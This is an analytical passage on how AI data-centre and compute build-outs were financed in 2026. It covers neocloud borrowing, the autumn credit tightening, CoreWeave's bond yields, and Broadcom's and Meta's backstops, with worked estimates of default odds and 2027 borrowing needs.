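If Broadcom backed the same share as in the first deal, it would guarantee about $600 billion. Its exposure at any one time would be lower, because the labs would repay earlier loans as new ones began. Broadcom would probably still need other companies to share the guarantees, or lenders willing to accept more risk. Epoch AI published the study in August, before lenders became more cautious that autumn.

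### Neoclouds and their customers' credit

The Information published the opposite view under the headline *Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*. The article is partner content, not news reporting, and draws on a panel discussion with executives from the neoclouds Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. All three companies need to raise large sums, so they have an interest in persuading investors that AI's main shortage is money.

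The executives' remarks only partly support the headline. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said capital markets would "always have money" to build for customers with strong credit ratings. Charles Fisher, Lambda's finance chief, said the difficulty could be "less of a capital problem and more of a choreography problem", because data centres take years to build and customers arrive much faster.

They complained mainly about lenders' attitude to other customers. Fisher said lenders worried that GPUs would lose their value within about six years and that demand came from only a handful of hyperscalers. Lambda had more than 10,000 customers on its public cloud, who provided about a third of its revenue. He considered them as loyal as cable television subscribers, but thousands of small companies would be much harder for a lender to assess than one contract with Microsoft.

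Nebius got around this with a backstop from Meta. As well as renting capacity, Meta agreed to buy any computing power that Nebius couldn't sell to others. Marc Boroditsky, Nebius' chief revenue officer, said the agreement let the company "utilize Meta's credit". This is similar to what Broadcom and Google did for Anthropic, except that the guarantor is a customer instead of a supplier.

The neoclouds' experience is therefore compatible with Epoch AI's conclusion. Lenders readily funded projects backed by a strong company but provided much less money for others. A neocloud that served start-ups could be short of capital even when the AI industry as a whole was not. If such a neocloud couldn't afford GPUs while chips were scarce, Nvidia could sell them to another buyer.

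Ownership of compute shifted towards the companies with the most money. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63% of the world's AI compute at the start of 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Better access to capital was probably one reason, but Google and Amazon also added large numbers of chips they had designed themselves.

### New supply or a larger share

New funding can add to the world's supply of compute or win a lab a larger share of it. There was a lot of existing compute to compete for, because frontier labs used a minority of the world's total. Epoch AI's tentative estimates for the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents, show where it was:

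| User or owner | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
| xAI | 600,000–700,000 |
| Google, all uses | About 4 million in operation |
| Meta, all uses | About 2.3 million owned |
| World | About 16 million in operation |

Google's AI lab, DeepMind, probably used slightly less than half of Google's AI compute, and Meta's lab perhaps half of Meta's. Much of the rest went to cloud customers and to the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Other companies used AI chips to run open-weight models, generate images or study biology.

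Epoch AI assumes a delay of about three months between the sale of a chip and its first use. With a six-month delay, the world would have had only about 12 million H100 equivalents in operation, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together would have used about 30% of them instead of 20%.

Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1, whose GPUs were already running, is the clearest case of a company spending money to get a larger share of existing compute. Much of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget probably had the same effect, because chip factories couldn't increase output within the year in response to its February funding.

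Of the loans for Anthropic's infrastructure, $15.2 billion paid for new data centre buildings, which added to the world's supply of powered space. The $34.5 billion for TPUs was less likely to increase the number of chips in 2026. By Patel's account, TSMC had already refused most of Google's request for extra wafers that year, so the TPUs Anthropic leased were largely ones Google could have used itself or sold to others. The money was more likely to add chips for the racks due in 2027, because TSMC had more time to expand before making them.

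Long commitments can also encourage suppliers to build, as the memory makers' contracts did. Some of SK Hynix's customers offered to pay for its production lines. When a lab signs a five-year lease, the cloud company can become more willing to order chips, and that order can help convince TSMC to build another factory. The effect takes years, and it weakens at every step because each supplier worries that the demand won't last.

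Once the frontier labs use most of the world's compute, they can grow only as fast as the total. To keep growing fourfold a year after that, with chips giving about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, total spending would have to grow by:

4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1 times a year

Epoch AI suggests $1 trillion as a starting point for AI capital spending in 2027. Spending would then have to reach $3.1 trillion in 2028 and about $9.5 trillion in 2029, close to a tenth of the world's present economic output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI had already begun to accelerate the economy dramatically.

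## The tightening of AI credit in autumn 2026

Epoch AI's August 2026 study found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. But by October, Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips*, described growing fear among the lenders who fund the boom. In November, Ma (2026), in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*, asked whether there was enough capital for every company's AI plans.

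### From $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September

The most quoted figures came from the Financial Times, which reported that global AI-related debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026). *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”，大摩判断：四季度或卷土重来* (高) describes a Morgan Stanley analysis with the same numbers.

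The 80% drop is from the year's highest month to its second-lowest. AI borrowers raised $466 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than twice the total for all of 2025. They averaged $52 billion a month, and September was 56% below that average.

The timing of a few companies' borrowing can cause a fall that large. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX accounted for about $254 billion of the nine-month total, most of it in the first half. In September no AI company sold investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider fairly safe) in the United States. SoftBank's sale of about $10 billion of riskier "junk" bonds made up over 40% of the month's worldwide total.

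Morgan Stanley called September a pause and said that the big companies had borrowed early, permits and local politics were holding up data centres, and higher interest rates had forced some projects to renegotiate their loans. The bank helps companies sell bonds, so it had a reason to sound reassuring. But the big companies did return to borrowing within months, as would be expected if they had merely borrowed early.

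The time of year explains little of the decline. The Chinese financial site JRJ reported that 17 companies sold investment-grade bonds in the United States on 2 November, the most in one day since September, so other borrowers had been busy in September. The US elections on 3 November don't explain much either, because Oracle and Alphabet both went to the bond market the day before. Lenders to individual data centres had more reason to wait for the results, since some of the ballots concerned local construction.

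### Two ways for a neocloud to borrow

A neocloud such as CoreWeave can sign a customer contract first, then borrow to buy the GPUs. The lenders have a claim on the customer's payments and on the chips. If the customer is Microsoft or Meta, the loan looks fairly safe even when the neocloud looks like a risky borrower.

A neocloud can also sell unsecured bonds, which are backed only by its promise to repay. This money can fund data centres that don't yet have customers. If the neocloud fails, lenders with claims on its contracts and chips take those first, and the bondholders share what is left.

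| Debt | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated data-centre bonds | Under 5% | Nearly 7% |
| CoreWeave's loans tied to strong customers | – | About 7% |
| Average US junk bond | – | 8.4% |
| New $5 billion loan to Volta, a neocloud | – | Over 11% |
| CoreWeave's plain bonds | 9.7% | 15–16% |

The 7% figure for CoreWeave comes from *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026), which says that 96% of the company's debt carries that rate. That share looks too high. In April alone, CoreWeave sold $2.75 billion of plain bonds at 9.75%. Those bonds are 5.5% of the roughly $50 billion of debt that Reuters reported in October, as quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026), which is more than the remaining 4%. The contrast between the two kinds of debt still holds.

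CoreWeave pays about 7% on its loans, while the 15% to 16% is what an investor would earn by buying the company's existing bonds at their fallen price. The April bonds were at 81 cents on the dollar on 14 October, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). CoreWeave's payments on those bonds didn't change, and it would face the higher rate only if it had to sell new ones.

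Most of the rise in CoreWeave's yield came from fear of default. Insuring $100 of its debt for a year cost $5.47 at the end of June and about $12 in mid-October, and that price depends mainly on the risk that CoreWeave won't pay. Interest rates were also rising for all borrowers. The Federal Reserve had raised its rate in September for the first time since 2023, and high inflation figures pushed up government bond yields on the day CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5%.

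Bloomberg reported that the insurance price implied odds of over 60% that CoreWeave would default within five years. Traders usually assume that lenders recover about 40% after a default, so the insurer would lose $60 for each $100:

$12 ÷ $60 = 20% chance of default a year

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% over five years

This overstates the odds that investors expected, because insurers also charge for taking the risk. CoreWeave replied that its signed contracts more than covered its debts. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that markets sometimes act irrationally (Phillips and Peck, 2026, *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*).

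A higher rate alone wouldn't necessarily ruin a neocloud. Suppose one borrowed the full $50,000 that it cost to install an H100 in 2024, at 15% instead of 7%:

$50,000 × 8% ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ $0.46 an hour

Dylan Patel put the full cost of owning and running an H100 at $1.40 an hour. Adding interest at about 7% would raise that to $1.86, still below the $2.35 that renters paid in March 2026. The profit would roughly halve, but only a chip without a customer would lose money, which was the risk that worried lenders.

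### Late buildings and customers who can leave

Bloomberg interviewed more than 30 bankers, investors and others involved in data-centre deals for a report published on 28 October. All of them said raising money had become clearly harder than a few months earlier, and many investors were worried about clauses that let customers leave. One hedge fund had turned down a data centre because a party to the contract could withdraw if the project ran more than three months late. A lawyer had seen similar deals with a limit of 180 days.

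Under these clauses, a neocloud can lose a customer if construction runs late, and it then has to find another for chips that have lost value in the meantime. According to Parekh, Anthropic can leave its $45 billion contract with Nscale, a neocloud planning to go public, if a large project in West Virginia is delayed. In August, Nscale was running about 25,000 of the almost 500,000 advanced chips it had planned.

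CoreWeave also leases buildings for 15 years or more but rents out the capacity for shorter periods. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) reports that one CoreWeave loan lasts about 24 months longer than the average customer contract backing it. To repay the last part of that loan, CoreWeave will have to renew those contracts or find new customers for old GPUs. Nvidia has promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until 2032, which should reassure lenders as long as they trust Nvidia.

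Some lenders also had little capacity left for new data-centre loans. An executive at a large European bank told Bloomberg that the bank was close to its limit for such lending, and that selling a loan or passing on the risk could take five months. Some insurers that share these risks had reached their limits months earlier. A bank near its limit may refuse a sound project, whatever interest the borrower offers.

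### Oracle, SoftBank and the postponed share sales

Oracle added to these worries in September when it sent a force majeure notice to delay payments on a New Mexico data centre that was behind schedule. In such a notice, a company claims that events outside its control excuse it from an obligation. Traders quoted about $18 billion of loans for the project at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar that month, according to the Taiwanese site yam News. The banks had struggled to sell the loans on because of the delays, doubts about the site's power supply and Oracle's debts. The rating agency S&P had already cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, one step above junk, in July.

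The discount hurt the next borrower but took no money from the New Mexico project, because the banks had already arranged its loans. Selling all $18 billion at 90 cents on the dollar would cost the banks $1.8 billion, and keeping the loans would leave them less room to lend.

SoftBank could still borrow in September, but its energy business, SB Energy, had trouble selling shares. SB Energy has contracts worth $430 billion, mostly with OpenAI, and needs $174 billion to fulfil them. By October its share sale, at a valuation of $50 billion, was on hold. Firmus, an Australian data-centre company backed by Nvidia, also shelved a share sale in which it had sought a valuation above $30 billion.

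Nebius's chief executive said the company had raised perhaps 20% of the roughly $250 billion it would need for its planned 5 gigawatts. A company building over several years doesn't need to raise all the money at the start, so this doesn't show that lenders had refused the rest.

### Dearer loans and refused loans

If a borrower pays 11% instead of 8% and builds anyway, credit has become more expensive without limiting compute. Tighter credit limits compute only if a borrower delays or cancels a project because it can't borrow at an affordable rate, and no better-funded company uses the chips instead.

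Published lists of troubled projects are poor evidence that tighter credit held back data centres. RegLayer, a firm that tracks regulation, counted at least 47 large US data-centre projects that developers delayed or withdrew, or that authorities blocked, in 2026. The count does not separate any projects that lacked money from those held up by local opposition, permits or power. Where reports name a cause, it is usually something other than money. Microsoft, for example, pulled out of Nscale's first British data centre, where the grid may not deliver power until the 2030s.

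There is better evidence that lenders refused some deals outright. The hedge fund rejected its data centre over the exit clause, the investment firm Carlyle passed on several deals, and another firm, KKR, was avoiding remote sites that would be hard to reuse. Other lenders may have funded the same projects, though, and developers rarely announce that they failed to get a loan. The number of projects stopped by a lack of credit is therefore unknown, but probably higher than news reports suggest.

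By October 2026, developers had sold about $22 billion of bonds backed by data-centre rents, barely as much as in the same period of 2025, although construction had grown greatly. This gives a rough idea of how far lending fell short. A Morgan Stanley strategist said such bonds become much harder to sell when borrowing costs approach 8%. Some developers probably borrowed elsewhere, but others may have waited.

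James Martin, a credit strategist at the bank SMBC, thought lenders were mostly charging more. He told Reuters that "there is still a price" for projects further from completion. On Volta's loan, for example, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs had to offer investors a bigger discount and more interest, which took the yield above 11%.

The strongest evidence that credit did not limit the industry as a whole comes from the chip suppliers. Memory makers still couldn't meet demand in October, so if a neocloud couldn't pay for its GPUs, another buyer was waiting for them. Tight credit limited some neoclouds but did not clearly reduce chip sales.

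### What the largest companies raised

The biggest technology companies borrowed heavily in the same weeks. In early November the Chinese broker Huachuang Securities compared the credit spreads they paid, meaning the extra interest above that on government bonds:

| Company | Bonds | Average credit spread |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $25 billion | 0.6 percentage points |
| Alphabet | €6 billion | 1.02 points, up from 0.84 in May |
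| Oracle | $10 billion | 2.91 points |
| Meta | At least $20 billion, planned | Not yet priced |

Oracle was raising about $20 billion in total, including shares. Even a company rated one step above junk could therefore raise money, though it paid almost five times Microsoft's spread. Huachuang expected the large cloud companies to sell over $60 billion of bonds in November, the most in any month that year, if Meta went ahead with its sale. On 30 November, CFi.CN, another Chinese financial site, still put Meta's bond sales for the year at $25 billion. Meta had raised about that much in May, so either the count left out the November sale or Meta hadn't completed it.

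Companies could also raise money in the wider market. US corporate bond sales had already broken their pandemic-era record by late October, according to *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* (Ehsan, 2026). Anthropic's record share sale in November showed that investors were also willing to risk owning shares in an AI lab.

None of the four largest cloud companies cut its spending plans for lack of funds. Late deliveries lowered Microsoft's forecast, but Huachuang doesn't say what caused the delays. If suppliers were late because they couldn't borrow, the credit squeeze had affected Microsoft indirectly.

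Tighter credit therefore favoured companies that could borrow cheaply, which could take over chips, sites or customers from neoclouds that couldn't. The research firm Gartner predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030. A sale to a hyperscaler would count towards that figure but might not reduce the number of GPUs running.

### Broadcom's backstop after October

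Epoch AI's August argument relied on Anthropic's loans, most of which Broadcom had promised to back. In late October, Bloomberg reported that the cost of insuring the debt of several companies, including Broadcom, SpaceX and Oracle, had risen sharply to levels more typical of junk-rated borrowers. Bloomberg gave no separate figure for Broadcom and left it off a list of record highs that included Oracle, SpaceX, Nvidia and Meta.

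The price of insurance against a Broadcom default can rise even if a default is unlikely, because banks that have lent a lot against the company's promises buy the insurance to reduce their exposure. But that exposure is a problem for the plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts in the same way. Tucker Roberts of Citadel Securities, a trading firm, warned that the difficulty might now be finding investors willing to take more risk on the same few companies, rather than finding a strong company to support the debt.

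The August conclusion holds for Anthropic in the short run, because the company had ample cash and none of the autumn reports describes its lenders withholding money they had already committed. The idea that other labs could repeat the arrangement many times looks weaker. In August Nvidia had announced plans with six investment firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time, but by late October the cost of insuring Nvidia's own debt was also at a record.

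OpenAI was more exposed than Anthropic because Oracle, CoreWeave and SB Energy were all building for it. If SB Energy can't raise its $174 billion, OpenAI will lose capacity it was counting on for later years. It could look for another supplier, but a replacement might not have a site or a power connection ready.

### Borrowing at the start of December

Companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion of market value between June and mid-November 2026. AI shares rallied at the end of November, but lenders remained cautious. S&P had put Meta's rating on a negative outlook, along with the debt of the two separate companies that finance its Louisiana and Texas data centres. In October, the bond investor Pimco had cut its holdings in a Meta data centre and an Oracle data centre by about half. The European Central Bank warned in November that several AI investments could lose value at once,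 and that this would make new projects harder to finance.

Borrowing had nevertheless continued. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a late-November market estimate of $599 billion. If this covers only the year so far and counts the same kinds of debt as Morgan Stanley's $466 billion, AI companies borrowed about $133 billion in October and November, or $67 billion a month, which is more than the average before the squeeze. The definitions may differ, however, and a Federal Reserve measure had already passed $680 billion by October.

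Companies will need to borrow even more in 2027. Morgan Stanley expects the six largest spenders to invest about $1.4 trillion that year. Mills reports that debt now pays for about a third of AI capital spending. At that share, the six would need to borrow:

$1.4 trillion ÷ 3 ≈ $470 billion

They borrowed $254 billion in the first nine months of 2026, an annual rate of about $340 billion. Their borrowing would therefore have to grow by almost 40%, while neoclouds with much weaker credit sought money from many of the same investors. Most of what they finance would open in 2027 or later, so any loss of compute from the autumn squeeze would not yet have been visible in December 2026.
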